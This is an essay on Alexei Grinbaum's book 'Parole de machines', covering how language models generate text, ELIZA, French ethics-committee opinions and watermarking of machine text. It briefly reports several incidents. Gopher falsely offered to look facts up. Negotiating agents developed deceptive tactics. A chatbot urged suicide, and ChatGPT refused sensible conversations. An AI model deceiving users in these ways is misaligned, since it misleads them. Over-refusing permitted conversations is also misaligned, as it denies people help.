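# Alexei Grinbaum's "Parole de machines" (2023) on speaking machines and language models

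## Talking programs and Grinbaum's earlier work, before 2022

*Parole de machines* ("The speech of machines") is a French book about language models by the physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum. HumenSciences published it in 2023, months after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which enables them to write and converse. They produce language without meaning what they say, yet people hear a speaker in them. Both ideas predate the book. People had confided in a talking program in the 1960s, and Grinbaum had been writing about machines and moral responsibility for several years before ChatGPT.

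### Grinbaum and the responsibility of machines

Grinbaum works near Paris at LARSIM, the philosophy of science group at the Saclay centre of the CEA, the French atomic and alternative energies commission. The CCNE, France's national ethics committee for health and the life sciences, lists the foundations of quantum theory as his main interest. He has also worked on the ethics of new technologies since 2003, according to Université Grenoble Alpes (2020), and he coordinated the French part of a European observatory on nanotechnology. His work later extended to robotics and artificial intelligence. He chairs the CEA's operational committee on digital ethics. He was also a member of the CNPEN, a pilot national advisory committee on digital ethics that began work in December 2019, and now sits on the CCNEN, the permanent body that replaced it.

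According to the published summary of *Les robots et le mal* ("Robots and evil"), Grinbaum (2019) considered who is responsible when machines do harm. He discussed household robots that inform on people, chatbots that insult them, and the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona on 18 March 2018, the first time an algorithm had caused a pedestrian's death. He argued that the solution is to keep machines from replacing humans as moral agents, rather than to make artificial intelligence benevolent. In his view, only chance, built in from the design stage, can free a machine of the responsibility that people want it to carry.

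Suppose a car can no longer stop and must hit one of two people. If a fixed rule selects the victim, onlookers can treat the rule as the car's judgement that one life counted for less, and they will want to blame the car. If the program chooses at random, they can find no such judgement to blame. The harm is the same in both cases, as Grinbaum acknowledged in *Randomness*, a discussion that the French telecoms company Orange published while the book was still due to appear as *Satanas Ex Machina*. He described the use of chance there as a way of "removing the machine from the field of ethical judgement". He had been working on the idea since at least *Délivrer l'ordinateur du mal* (Grinbaum, 2017), a text on the value of chance for a learning machine. Cairn.info's *Alexei Grinbaum* page also lists his 2018 article "Against transparency".

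A drawback of the proposal is that the family of the person who died can reasonably ask why it was her, and after a lottery nobody can give them a reason. The draw does not clear the engineers of blame either, since they decided to use it and chose which outcomes it would cover. This second point does little to weaken Grinbaum's argument, because his claim is about the machine, and if the machine cannot carry the blame, people have to.

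### How a language model writes

Chance also has a place, for different reasons, in the programs that *Parole de machines* is about. Before a language model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words stored as numbers. *L'IA generative et la science*, a set of slides by Grinbaum from April 2025, shows two passages only as lists of these numbers, made with the tokenizer (the cutting program) of OpenAI's GPT-4. In the second list, the sequence 17236, 43629, 15592 occurs twice, with the number 13 in between. The first list also ends in 13, so a reader could guess that 13 is a full stop without knowing what either passage is about or what language it is in.

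The model takes a list of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program then selects one token, adds it to the end of the list and repeats the computation on the longer list. It stops when it selects a special token that marks the end of the text.

A tokenizer might cut the opening "The kettle is" into four tokens, "The", "ket", "tle" and "is", and store them as 12, 880, 41 and 7. These numbers and all the probabilities below are invented.

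| Text so far | Probabilities for the next token (invented) | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle is | hot 0.55; boiling 0.25; on 0.12; all others 0.08 | boiling |
| The kettle is boiling | full stop 0.60; over 0.22; again 0.10; all others 0.08 | full stop |
| The kettle is boiling. | end of text 0.70; The 0.12; Turn 0.08; all others 0.10 | end of text |

In the first row, the program did not choose the most probable token. A program that always did would write "hot" every time, but chatbots usually draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "boiling" comes up in a quarter of the runs. The program computes each probability from all the preceding text, without checking an actual kettle. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step. Here it is 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.105, so about one run in ten would give exactly "The kettle is boiling."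 and stop.

The probabilities come from training, in which the program predicts each next token in an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, whenever the prediction is poor. The magazine Nota (2023) stressed how little else is involved. If 117 stands for "Paris" and 523 for "France", the program connects the two numbers only because the words often occur close together in the training texts. The computer scientist Vincent Guigue described the same process more generously in Université Paris-Saclay's *Generative AI* (2025). He explained that a model places each word as a point in a mathematical space, where words that are closer together are more alike in meaning. Regular shifts in that space correspond to changes such as masculine to feminine or singular to plural. The two accounts are compatible, since the model derives the positions from the statistics.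 But someone who has heard only Nota's account will find it obvious that the program has nothing to do with meaning, which may not be obvious from Guigue's.

To turn a text predictor into a chatbot, Guigue said, OpenAI trained its model further on questions and answers, then had people rate ten answers to each question to steer the system towards the more relevant ones. The replies read as if somebody had understood the question. In Guigue's account, however, the system still only separates likely text from unlikely text, and its mistakes come out in the same confident tone as its correct answers.

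### ELIZA and its users

People can hear a speaker in something much simpler. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented ELIZA, a program that held a typed conversation in the role of a psychotherapist. He chose the school of Carl Rogers, in which the therapist avoids giving direction and helps patients find their own answers. The choice was shrewd, because such a therapist can answer nearly everything with a question and need not show any knowledge of the world.

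ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords from a list that Weizenbaum had written, and used no training data or probabilities. Each keyword came with patterns for taking the sentence apart and templates for putting a reply together, and the program swapped the pronouns. Under a rule of this type, "I am worried about my exam" matches the pattern "I am" followed by anything. The program keeps the remainder, changes "my" to "your", and puts it into a template: "How long have you been worried about your exam?" Some keywords triggered a stock question. If a sentence contained the word "computer", ELIZA could ask whether the user meant ELIZA in particular, an example that *Ethical issues of conversational agents* (2021), from the national digital ethics committee (CNPEN), repeats. When no keyword matched, the program used a remark that fits anywhere, such as a request to go on.

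Some users liked ELIZA immediately. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, started typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. This is a single anecdote, but it has lasted because she knew what the program was. The tendency is now called the "ELIZA effect", which CNPEN defined as unconsciously treating an exchange with a computer as a human conversation.

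### The committee's opinion of 2021

The committee had taken up chatbots because the French Prime Minister asked for work on the subject in July 2019. Grinbaum and the computer scientist Laurence Devillers were the co-rapporteurs, the members who led the drafting. The committee adopted the opinion unanimously on 15 September 2021, and CNPEN announced it on 9 November in a press release, *Agents conversationnels* (2021).

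Much of the opinion concerns projection, in which people attribute thoughts, feelings or intentions to a machine because of what it says. The committee traced the habit back to the ancient oracles. People credit anything that addresses them in their own language, whether a statue, a god, an animal or a machine, with a gender, a will, desires and consciousness. The illusion usually lasts only a moment, but it can persist, and manufacturers can strengthen it with a name, a tone of voice or a manner of speaking. The committee was troubled by chatbots' use of the word "I" but thought that banning it everywhere would cause as many problems as it solved.

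The committee stated unequivocally that a chatbot does not understand the sentences it receives or produces, so it has no bad intention when it says something false. CNPEN already called the newest language models "asemantic", meaning that they process language without access to what the words mean, and the term became important in Grinbaum's own writing. The committee did not conclude that such models are harmless or neutral, because users give meaning to whatever the models produce, and the sentences therefore have moral and political effects.

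The committee wrongly described the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, as learning without regard for word order. A transformer receives information about the position of each token. The committee also gave "lyrical milk" as an example of a phrase that a program without common sense might produce. Its example in the 2020 public consultation had been "black milk", the opening words of "Todesfuge", Paul Celan's poem about the death camps, so a strange phrase is not enough to show that nobody meant it. The committee partly conceded this in the consultation, where it asked whether words that are strange but beautiful might excuse a chatbot from imitating human speech.

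The hardest cases were "deadbots", chatbots that imitate a dead person. A young Canadian had used OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, to talk with an imitation of his dead girlfriend, and he reported that the chatbot seemed to perceive emotions. Like Weizenbaum's secretary, he knew it was a program. The committee concluded that telling users they are talking to a machine helps them control the projection but does not remove it.

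It did not want to eliminate projection, because projection may make a medical chatbot work better. But it held that no user should ever come to see a chatbot as a responsible person. It assigned responsibility to the user, the developer, the people who select the training data and the manufacturer, in shares that depend on the case. *Les robots et le mal* takes the same position but proposes chance as a remedy, which none of the thirteen recommendations mentions.

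The first recommendation asks manufacturers to limit the personification of chatbots and to warn users about its effects. The second is that anyone who talks to a chatbot should learn, clearly and in a suitable form, that it is a machine. Several others follow from the same worry:

- Default names, pronouns and voices should avoid bias, and owners of a private chatbot should be able to change them.
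- A chatbot should not return insults or report the user to an authority.
- A manufacturer whose chatbot can influence behaviour must disclose this and obtain consent, which the user can withdraw, and must try to rule out threats and malicious manipulation.
- Patients must not be able to confuse a medical chatbot with a doctor, and public authorities should regulate chatbots in toys.
- Parliament should regulate deadbots only after a wide public debate, and their developers should follow rules on consent, vocabulary and how long the program may run.

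The remaining recommendations deal with chatbots that read bodily data, chatbots at work, and "guardian angel" programs that watch over a user's privacy.

About a hundred people and institutions answered CNPEN's consultation, but the committee chose not to tally their answers. It also interviewed a handful of specialists. The claim that projection is spontaneous and unavoidable therefore rests on expert judgement and striking cases, with no measurement of how many users project, how strongly or for how long. CNPEN acknowledged this gap and called for research on the long-term effects. If information cannot stop users from projecting, a duty to inform them will solve only part of the problem. The more demanding request, to make chatbots less like persons, runs against the interest of companies that CNPEN described as keen to sell "virtual characters".

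In 2021 this debate was still largely about the future. Most chatbots then followed strategies set in advance by their developers, and users found them unimaginative. In 2022 Grinbaum co-wrote a paper in favour of watermarks, patterns placed in machine-made text so that its origin can be recognised later. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and it had more than 100 million users within two months. Grinbaum told Université Paris-Saclay that the committee had anticipated the scale of the issues. The committee published a second opinion, on generative systems, in 2023. *Parole de machines* came out the same year, when many people had just had their first conversation with a language model.

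## The argument of 2022 and 2023: text without meaning and the speaker people imagine

Grinbaum had published the premises of his argument two months before ChatGPT appeared. In *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language* (2022), he and Laurynas Adomaitis, a colleague at Saclay, argued that any sufficiently long text produced by a machine should carry a mark of its origin. The French national digital ethics committee (CNPEN) then took up much of the same reasoning in *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), an opinion it adopted on 30 June 2023 after a request from the minister for digital affairs. Grinbaum was a member, but the wording is the committee's. The five steps below come from these two texts, not from the book.

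1. A language model computes with numbers that stand for pieces of text and selects each new piece by its probability.
2. It has no access to what the words mean to people. Its output is therefore asemantic, and the machine means nothing by it.
3. People hear a speaker all the same. They understand the sentences at once and attribute knowledge, feelings or a character to whatever produced them.
4. They may then trust, obey or grow attached to something that cannot answer for its words, and they lose track of which texts have an author who can.
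5. Designers should mark machine-made text and make the machines seem less like persons. Users keep a share of the responsibility for what they do with the text.

One of the paper's examples comes from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind presented in 2021. A user asked about the history of Prague Castle. Gopher replied that it might not have learned this and offered to look it up. The user accepted, and Gopher gave a founding date of 880 and named two kings who had enlarged the castle. It had not looked anything up. The offer was only a likely continuation of the conversation, but the user took it at face value and so had reason to think that the answer came from a reference work. The answer also contained an error, because Gopher placed Ferdinand V in the sixteenth century and he reigned in the nineteenth.

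This user would have learned nothing new from a watermark, since they already knew that Gopher was a program. The example is also dated, because chatbots connected to a search engine can now make the same offer and carry it out. A user who accepts is no longer misled, although the model still generates its words by probability. Gopher's user was misled because no search took place, regardless of whether Gopher meant its words.

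### Why the words are said to mean nothing

CNPEN justified the second step by arguing that generative systems work only with numerical representations and that their output has only the meaning people project onto it, because only people can interpret the words in the real world. The committee did not think that training on human ratings changes this, because the ratings bring the answers closer to human values without making the system understand what those values mean.

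The use of numbers does not by itself settle the matter, since a text message also travels as numbers and keeps its meaning. The argument depends on the link between words and the things they refer to, which philosophers call symbol grounding. Without that link, a model can still capture something about how the senses of words are related. As Guigue explained, it places words with related senses close together, so "kettle" is near "teapot" and far from "treaty". In the committee's view, the model still has nothing that connects the word "kettle" to kettles. Others think that this underrates the models. In *Robots parleurs*, a review of Thibaut Giraud's book on the same subject, Anselin (2026) wrote that they seem to build an internal representation of what they talk about.

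The committee illustrated its point with a conversation in which a user asked LaMDA, a Google language model, when Yuri Gagarin had landed on the Moon. LaMDA twice produced the correct answer, that he had not. When the user then asked what Gagarin had collected in space, the reply included samples of Moon rock. A person who had meant the first two answers could hardly have added the rocks. People contradict themselves too, but the committee's argument does not depend on such errors. By its reasoning, a model that never made a mistake would be just as asemantic, because it would produce its sentences in the same way. No improvement in the answers could therefore count against this position, which anyone who judges understanding by performance will find hard to accept.

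### How the speaker appears

The committee traced projection to language. People think and judge in words, so the literal meaning of a sentence comes to mind before they can decide whether anybody meant it. CNPEN distinguished three things that users then attribute to a model: knowledge, because it seems to know a great deal; emotions, even when they know it is a program; and moral qualities, when they find it kind, attentive or preachy. Attributing moral qualities to the machine can lead users to hold it responsible for what it produces.

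ELIZA's users had shown that knowing about the machine does not prevent this. Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggested that an emotional response takes very little time, and that the user's knowledge seems to be suspended for that moment. They cited a 1978 psychology article on projection as a defence mechanism, which is thin support for a claim about chatbots. Their other evidence was the Canadian who talked with an imitation of his dead girlfriend. He asked whether it was really her, and the program answered "Of course it is me!" and teased him for asking. He replied that she had died. The 2023 opinion allowed that people can learn to resist these immediate projections, but only with particular training that many users lack. That gives education a larger role than the committee's 2021 opinion did.

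Harm can occur without anyone intending it. The paper described a 2017 experiment in which two programs learned to negotiate in ordinary language and developed deceptive tactics to reach their goals, though nobody had designed those tactics. A chatbot's sentence urging a user to commit suicide is also dangerous without any intent behind it, because the user may take it as advice. The committee again acknowledged that projection can make medical advice more convincing, but this is a benefit only when the advice is right.

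The committee asked suppliers to use controls and filters to reduce projection, and asked designers not to alter the generated language more than necessary. These requests can conflict. A filter that removed every expression of feeling would make a chatbot seem less like a person, but it would also spoil the dialogue in a short story a user had asked for.

### A word hidden in the letters

Grinbaum and Adomaitis mainly asked for machine-written text to carry a mark, modelled on a supposed code in the Bible. In 1994 three researchers reported equidistant letter sequences, words spelled by letters at a fixed interval, in the Hebrew text of Genesis, which is 78,604 letters long. The researchers believed that these words gave the dates of birth and death of famous rabbis who lived centuries after the text was settled. In 1999 a rival group used similar methods to find equally "significant" patterns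 in Tolstoy's *War and Peace*. Grinbaum and Adomaitis agreed that the Bible code does not exist, but they saw that a machine's text could contain such a code by design. A text from GPT-3 might repeat the letters G, P, T, each 256 places after the one before, or simply have an "o" at every 64th character.

A shorter interval shows the method in one sentence: "Water for coffee boils on the top burner." Without the spaces, and in groups of five letters, it becomes:

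wate**R** forc**O** ffee**B** oils**O** nthe**T** opbu**R** ner

Every fifth letter, read in order, spells "robot" over and over. A program could produce such text by checking each candidate token and rejecting any that would put the wrong letter in one of those positions. At an interval of five, this rules out most sentences. At an interval of 256, it affects about one word in fifty, so readers probably wouldn't notice. Grinbaum and Adomaitis expected language models to do this easily, but they didn't report testing it.

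They also wrote that no such code exists in human texts, which is true only of a code that repeats. About 2% of the letters in English are G, 2% are P and 9% are T, so the chance of finding G, P and T in three given places is roughly 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.09 = 0.000036. If the letters are 256 places apart, the sequence could start at 9,488 places in a text of 10,000 letters. The expected number of accidental matches is therefore about 0.34, and more than a quarter of human texts of that length would contain at least one "GPT". Two in a row would occur by accident in about one text in 90,000. A detector therefore has to look for repetition of a word at an interval, both fixed in advance, because someone free to try every word at every interval will find messages in any long book.

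Editing is a greater difficulty, as two small changes to the sentence show.

| Sentence | Every fifth letter |
|---|---|
| Water for coffee boils on the top burner | R O B O T R |
| Water for coffee warms on the top burner | R O W O T R |
| Water for tea boils on the top burner | R E L H B R |

Replacing "boils" with "warms" changes only one marked letter, because the words are the same length. "Tea" is three letters shorter than "coffee", so that substitution moves every later letter three places forward. A long text suffers less damage, because the marked letters after the edit are still 256 apart and a detector that tries every starting point can find the pattern again. But a single "GPT" stretches over 513 letters, or about a hundred words, so somebody who adds or removes a few letters in every second or third sentence will leave almost no complete copy. A paraphrase or a translation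 will leave none.

The paper rejected marks based on spelling variants because copy editors often change them. The same objection applies to the letter code it proposed, since changing "color" to "colour" shifts everything that follows. Grinbaum and Adomaitis nevertheless wrote that the code met their technical requirements, including resistance to deliberate editing.

### Whether the duty depends on the missing meaning

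The paper derived the duty to mark machine text from two premises, that language models produce text without meaning and that people tend to project a speaker onto it. Even if the first premise is false and the models do mean what they produce, a newspaper reader would still want to know whether a journalist stood behind an article, and a teacher would still want to see the student's own thinking. A student who hands in a ghostwritten essay has cheated even though the human ghostwriter meant every word.

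The legend the paper cites in support leads to the same conclusion. The prophet Jeremiah makes a golem, an artificial man, so perfect that it can speak. The golem warns him that people who meet in the street will no longer know whether God or Jeremiah made the other person, and it advises him to unmake it. The advice is sensible, and nothing in the story suggests that the golem doesn't mean it. The harm comes from people's confusion about who made whom.

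Projection alone is a weaker reason for watermarks than it first appears. The people who talked to Gopher and to the imitation of the dead woman knew they were using a program. If knowing this does not prevent projection, as the paper maintained, a watermark that tells them so will not prevent it either. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accepted that watermarks would not stop chatbots from manipulating emotions. Projection supports the committee's other request, to make chatbots less like persons. A watermark helps mainly when readers do not know where a text came from, as with a political article or an anonymous review.

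The mark is therefore justified by the reader's interest in knowing who is responsible for a text. CNPEN came close to saying so when it contrasted a responsible agent with the asemantic speech of a system that can bear no responsibility. But that contrast combines two separate questions, whether a speaker means what it says and who is responsible for what is said. A small child means what it says but is not fully responsible for it, and a bank is responsible for an automatic statement that no employee wrote.

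Grinbaum's practical advice also rests on responsibility. In the interview *IA : les filigranes au service de l'intégrité scientifique* (Le Meur, 2024), he described a researcher, Alice, who is unhappy with the abstract of her article and has ChatGPT make it more striking. He saw no problem with this if she rereads and corrects the text and declares the help, but he called it unacceptable for her to copy the text without reading it and keep quiet about its source. His judgement would be the same even if ChatGPT understood every word, because Alice signs the article.

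The case for watermarks therefore depends less on the claim that models mean nothing than the paper suggested. The claim matters more to the question of blame. If a machine could mean what it produced, people would have a stronger reason to treat it as a moral agent, and Grinbaum had opposed treating machines that way since his work on robots.

### From letters to tokens, and into law

By 2023 the committee was describing a different kind of mark. It cited the 2022 paper, but its watermark was a regularity in the random choice of tokens. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (Räz, 2024) explains the best-known version, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Before the program chooses each token, a secret rule based on the previous token divides the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. In the simplest form, the program may choose only green tokens.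 After "The kettle is", for example, "hot" might be red and "boiling" green, so the program would write "boiling" or another green word.

A detector that knows the rule counts the green tokens. In a human text, about half the tokens will be green, and the chance that all of 20 tokens are green is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Replacing a word affects the count only for that word and the next one, whatever the length of the new word. An editor has to change a substantial part of the text to remove the mark.

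This method works poorly on predictable text. After "Barack", nearly all the probability falls on "Obama", and if "Obama" is red, the program must either write something odd or break its own rule. A model quoting the opening of Genesis can't vary its words to hide a signal. Räz worried that detection would therefore work less well for groups of people who mostly need predictable text. He also worried about the secret rule, because a company that keeps it private gains the power to decide who wrote what, but publishing it makes the mark easier to remove.

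CNPEN wanted watermarks that resist removal and that a single program can detect in text from any company's model, however that model splits text into tokens. Marks based on letters can be detected this way because letters are the same for every model, but they are easy to remove. Marks based on tokens resist removal better but depend on how each model splits text. The committee left how to balance the two requirements to further research, and Grinbaum told Le Meur in February 2024 that nobody had a complete solution. He said that text was much harder to mark than images or sound and that no watermark could resist every attack. He still expected marking to become compulsory in 2025.

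The marking duty in the European Union's AI Act did not apply until 2 August 2026. Grinbaum had quoted the provision, Article 50(2), in his slides of April 2025. Providers must mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. The duty does not cover tools that only help with standard editing. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gave the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

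Puel (2026) reported in *Pouvons-nous encore marquer les machines ?* that the American company Anthropic announced an invisible watermark for the text of its Claude models soon after the August date. Some critics feared that the watermark would make the writing worse, but Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts rejected this claim.

In 2022, Grinbaum and Adomaitis objected to marks that only an insider with a key could read. They wanted a mark that an attentive reader could find with a little effort. The law requires only that machines can detect the mark. Ball (2026) complained in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most of the people the mark should inform have no access to the detectors.

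## The myths and literary works in the book

In *Parole de machines*, Grinbaum again asked for hidden marks in machine text, this time with the letters G, P, T repeating every 239 characters. The book is more literary than his papers. Kati Bremme (2023) introduced it as a work of philosophy and poetry and printed four pages of extracts in *MédIAs Nouvelle génération*, an issue of France Télévisions' trend review. In the extracts, Grinbaum wrote that people who live among talking machines have a duty to connect stories about technology with the stories that formed their culture, and to look for motifs that link what seems unprecedented to the language they inherited.

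Critics often call language models parrots. Grinbaum replied that a generative system is much more than a parrot that imitates us, because it constructs its sentences instead of copying and pasting them, and does so in a radically different way from humans. His own comparisons must also fit what the program does.

### The golem

Grinbaum had been writing about the golem, an artificial man of Jewish legend, since 2010. Golems had only a small place in Jewish thought, but medieval accounts describe making one with incantations based on permutations of Hebrew letters, according to The New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*. Apprich's *Introduction* retells the most famous story, in which Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague shapes a giant from riverbank clay and brings it to life by writing *emet* ("truth") on its forehead. In many versions he stops it by rubbing out the first letter, which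 leaves *met* ("dead").

For "The nanotechnological golem" (2010), Grinbaum chose a medieval story from the Rhineland in which Jeremiah unmakes his golem because nobody can tell it from a human being. At the time, he drew a lesson about the maker, as Thorstensen reported in *Creating Golems* (2017). Jeremiah could not be content with knowing how to make a man and had to make one. Grinbaum thought that modern scientists are like Jeremiah because they accept knowledge as true only if they can turn it into working technique.

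Grinbaum opened his slides of April 2025 with a similar idea, the physicist Richard Feynman's remark "What I cannot create, I do not understand". Beside it he put a comment by the computer scientist Vladimir Vapnik that the question is imitation versus understanding. Language models connect the two remarks, because the engineers who build them still disagree about what happens inside them. This is consistent with Feynman's remark, since he did not say that people understand whatever they can create.

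In 2013 Grinbaum and Chris Groves compared the golem of Prague with modern technology on four points, which Thorstensen listed as purpose, reversibility, machine-like obedience and responsibility. Some of these points apply to language models better than others.

| Point | Golem of Prague | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The rabbi makes it for chores and to protect his community | Companies train it on text, and users find their own uses for it |
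| Reversibility | The rabbi rubs out one letter | A company can close its own service but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded |
| Obedience | It carries out orders mechanically | It usually follows instructions, but the same request can bring different answers |
| Responsibility | It has one known maker | Developers, manufacturers and users share the responsibility |

By 2022 Grinbaum was more interested in the people who meet the golem than in its maker. In arguing for watermarks, Grinbaum and Adomaitis used the legend of Jeremiah but not its ending, in which he destroys his creation, because they wanted to save the technology. They feared that if confusion spread, people might abandon language models or the models might get a bad name, and they thought marking the text would help to prevent this. They also thought that a language model might advise people to shut it down, as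 the golem does, and that people might wrongly believe that it meant this.

The comparison fails here because the legend depends on a golem that understands its situation better than Jeremiah does. A story in the Talmud fits the argument better. The scholar Rava makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him and gets no answer. Zeira concludes that the man is artificial and tells him to return to dust. Zeira assumes that only people talk, so a language model would pass his test. In the extracts that Bremme published, Grinbaum wrote that the spread of machine text is destroying this exclusive link between language and humans.

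The parallel between letters and tokens is weaker than it looks. A golem comes to life because its maker uses the right letters, in the language that the rabbis believed God had spoken. Token numbers are arbitrary, so OpenAI could have stored the full stop as 14 instead of 13, and a model trained with that number would work just as well. The *Sefer Yetzirah*, an early Jewish text on creation, also counts 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 pairs of letters. Golem-makers recited such combinations systematically, whereas a language model gives nearly all possible combinations of tokens a probability close to zero.

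In the published extracts, Grinbaum kept the 2022 conclusion but left out the golem. He called the need to distinguish human from machine speech "a new ethical imperative" and supported it with ordinary cases. A teacher can hardly punish a student for plagiarism for a generated essay, because the text is original. If a generated text insults someone, people must be able to trace where it came from. These cases support a duty to mark machine text better than the golem legend does, because the reader can see who suffers when the mark is missing.

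### A new testament, and numbers that become words

The extracts begin under the heading "Towards a new testament of artificial intelligence: design proposals". In the Bible, a testament is an agreement between God and a people, and Christians believe that Jesus brought a new one. Grinbaum proposed ways to build chatbots that people can live with. He approved of filters against insults and dangerous advice, but he thought any attempt to put good and evil in a "digital sheath" would have victims of its own. ChatGPT was already refusing sensible conversations, including some that could have helped or relieved the user. He feared that people would begin to write in the same sterile way.

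"Testament" is only partly the right name for these proposals. A testament in the sense of a covenant binds two parties, but a machine that cannot answer for its words cannot promise anything, so all the obligations fall on the people who make and use it.

Grinbaum also wrote that "what machines do to us, we do to others", which reads like a twist on the Golden Rule of the Gospels, to treat others as you would like them to treat you. He meant that users unconsciously imitate chatbots and repeat the habits with other people. Only records of how people write and talk over several years can confirm this claim about behaviour.

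Two years after the book, Grinbaum (2025) returned to the Gospels in *Et le nombre s'est fait verbe* ("And number became word"), a lecture to the cognitive studies department of the École normale supérieure in Paris on 16 December. He asked whether people should trust artificial intelligence and whether talking machines are changing the human condition. The title adapts John's Gospel, which opens with "In the beginning was the Word" and says a few verses later that the Word became flesh, when God enters the world as a man. Grinbaum replaced the Word with number, and flesh with the word. He had written more plainly in the 2023 book that a machine's language is the result of a calculation and that its words derive from numbers.

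The title accurately describes the last step of text generation, when software turns the chosen number back into text. But the training texts were words before they were numbers, and in that respect the opening of John's Gospel fits a language model better than Grinbaum's version of it.

### Drowned cities and a sentence by Arendt

In the last extract that Bremme chose, Grinbaum compared the language of machines to the water that covers the temples of Alexandria and the streets of Venice. It swallows up our joys and sorrows, he wrote, and poetry fades before "the new speakers from California" because it no longer seems relevant. The image conveys the quantity and indifference of machine text. Grinbaum stressed that the machines do not aim to wipe out civilisation. They optimise mathematical functions, and this has unforeseen effects on people, which he thought would surprise only a few computer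 scientists.

The sea fits Grinbaum's claim that the words are asemantic better than the golem does, since nobody expects the sea to mean anything. But companies choose to release language models, which makes them unlike a tide. Language models also derive their sentences from human writing, including poems, while seawater takes nothing from the temples it covers. Grinbaum ended by making people responsible for the continuity of their culture, which suggests he did not think the flood was unstoppable.

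Grinbaum used the philosopher Hannah Arendt to describe the time before talking machines. In the late 1950s she wrote that whatever people do, know or experience makes sense only insofar as they can speak about it. Grinbaum declared this obsolete, arguing that humans have lost their monopoly on the speech used in public debate. That conclusion does not follow, because Arendt's point was that people need speech to make sense of their lives, which can be true however many machines produce sentences. Grinbaum's own view, that generated sentences acquire meaning only in the eyes of the user, is consistent with her claim.

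### Heidegger on speech and responsibility

The April 2025 presentation, also later than the book, ends with a slide called "Responsibility and merit", on which Grinbaum quoted a few lines from the first of Martin Heidegger's conversations on a country path, written towards the end of the Second World War. In the dialogue, the speakers have been asking who introduced a term they are using, and none of them did. In the quoted lines, a teacher remarks that in the region where they are staying, everything is in the best order only if nobody has done it. A scientist finds this mysterious, since it leaves nothing to be responsible for. The teacher answers that it is the region of speech, which is accountable only to itself.

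Grinbaum's subject was generative AI in science, and earlier slides covered programs that carry out research. If a program generates an article, it is hard to say who deserves credit for the sentences or who is responsible for the mistakes. Heidegger's lines express that difficulty well but do little to resolve it. His speakers are people who adopt a word and can explain what they mean by it. A laboratory could not work on the principle that no one is responsible for its texts, and Grinbaum has never proposed this. He expected the researcher Alice to correct ChatGPT's abstract before using it.

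### What a legend can support

In 2010 Grinbaum made only a modest claim for his method. Thorstensen quoted him as suggesting that people compare themselves with someone like Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek myth whose wings led to his son's death, to see whether present technology raises the same questions. Myths also preserve a range of human reactions to things that seem alive, which is useful to anyone trying to foresee how people will treat a chatbot.

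*Experimental Narratives* (2023) offers some evidence that people still draw on this range. People and GPT wrote stories from prompts about artificial humans, and both followed the pattern of Pygmalion, the sculptor in Ovid who falls in love with his own statue. Only the people also wrote about loneliness, violence towards humanoids or society's disapproval. Eleven stories dealt with grief. In one of them, an artificial human took the place of someone a man had lost, much as in the case of the Canadian and his chatbot. The evidence is limited because people may write what films have taught them to expect, and one participant had *Ex Machina* in mind.

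Legends cannot show how a language model works. Anselin thought it likely that models build an internal representation of what their text describes, but researchers will have to examine the models to find out. Legends also cannot be used to predict how a technology will turn out. Thorstensen pointed out that people who retell the golem's story already know how it ends, while the effects of a new technology are still to come.

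The choice of version also affects the moral, so a writer who already favours caution or enthusiasm can find a golem story that supports that view. Thorstensen noted that until about 1840 the story was mainly about a rabbi's mastery of the holy word, so one could equally conclude that the danger lies with whoever controls language. *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks* used the golem and the dybbuk, a spirit that possesses the living, to argue that people should embrace the new technologies while respecting their limits. Jeremiah's golem, by contrast, recommends its own destruction.

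*The Golem and The Leviathan* contrasts two images. The golem presents technology as a helpful creature that somebody must control, while the Leviathan stands for a difficult compromise between values. Scholars of irresponsibility rely more on the golem, but Grinbaum's complaint about over-filtered chatbots fits the Leviathan, because the designers he criticised had plenty of control over their machine and, in his view, let the fear of harm outweigh everything else.

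His comparisons may also encourage the projection he warned against. A 2025 article in the French review La Vie des idées argued that metaphors that credit devices with intelligence, learning or agency are less innocent than they seem. It found them throughout Silicon Valley's transhumanist writing, with its "spiritual machines". The golem goes further than these metaphors because it talks, understands and gives good advice. Readers who picture a chatbot as a golem already assume that there is a speaker, which Grinbaum considers imaginary.

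The extracts in Bremme don't answer this objection directly, but they suggest a reply. Grinbaum wrote that users place non-human speech within their own culture and history just by interacting with the machine. If so, they will bring stories to it whatever philosophers do, and a writer can at least choose the stories carefully. He added that when a projection has a real effect on users, it is real for them, "in the mode of as if". A legend can describe that experience without implying that anyone is inside the machine.

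This answer is only partly convincing, because Grinbaum also held that people respond to an imagined speaker even when they know it is imaginary. Knowing that the golem is just a comparison may therefore not protect his readers. An experiment could test this. Some people would read about Jeremiah's golem and others about the drowned cities, then everyone would talk to the same chatbot and say what they think it feels.

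## Reception and dispute, 2023 to 2026

Reviews of *Parole de machines* are hard to find, as is evidence that it won a prize or was translated. Bremme's four pages in France Télévisions' trend review are mostly Grinbaum's own text.

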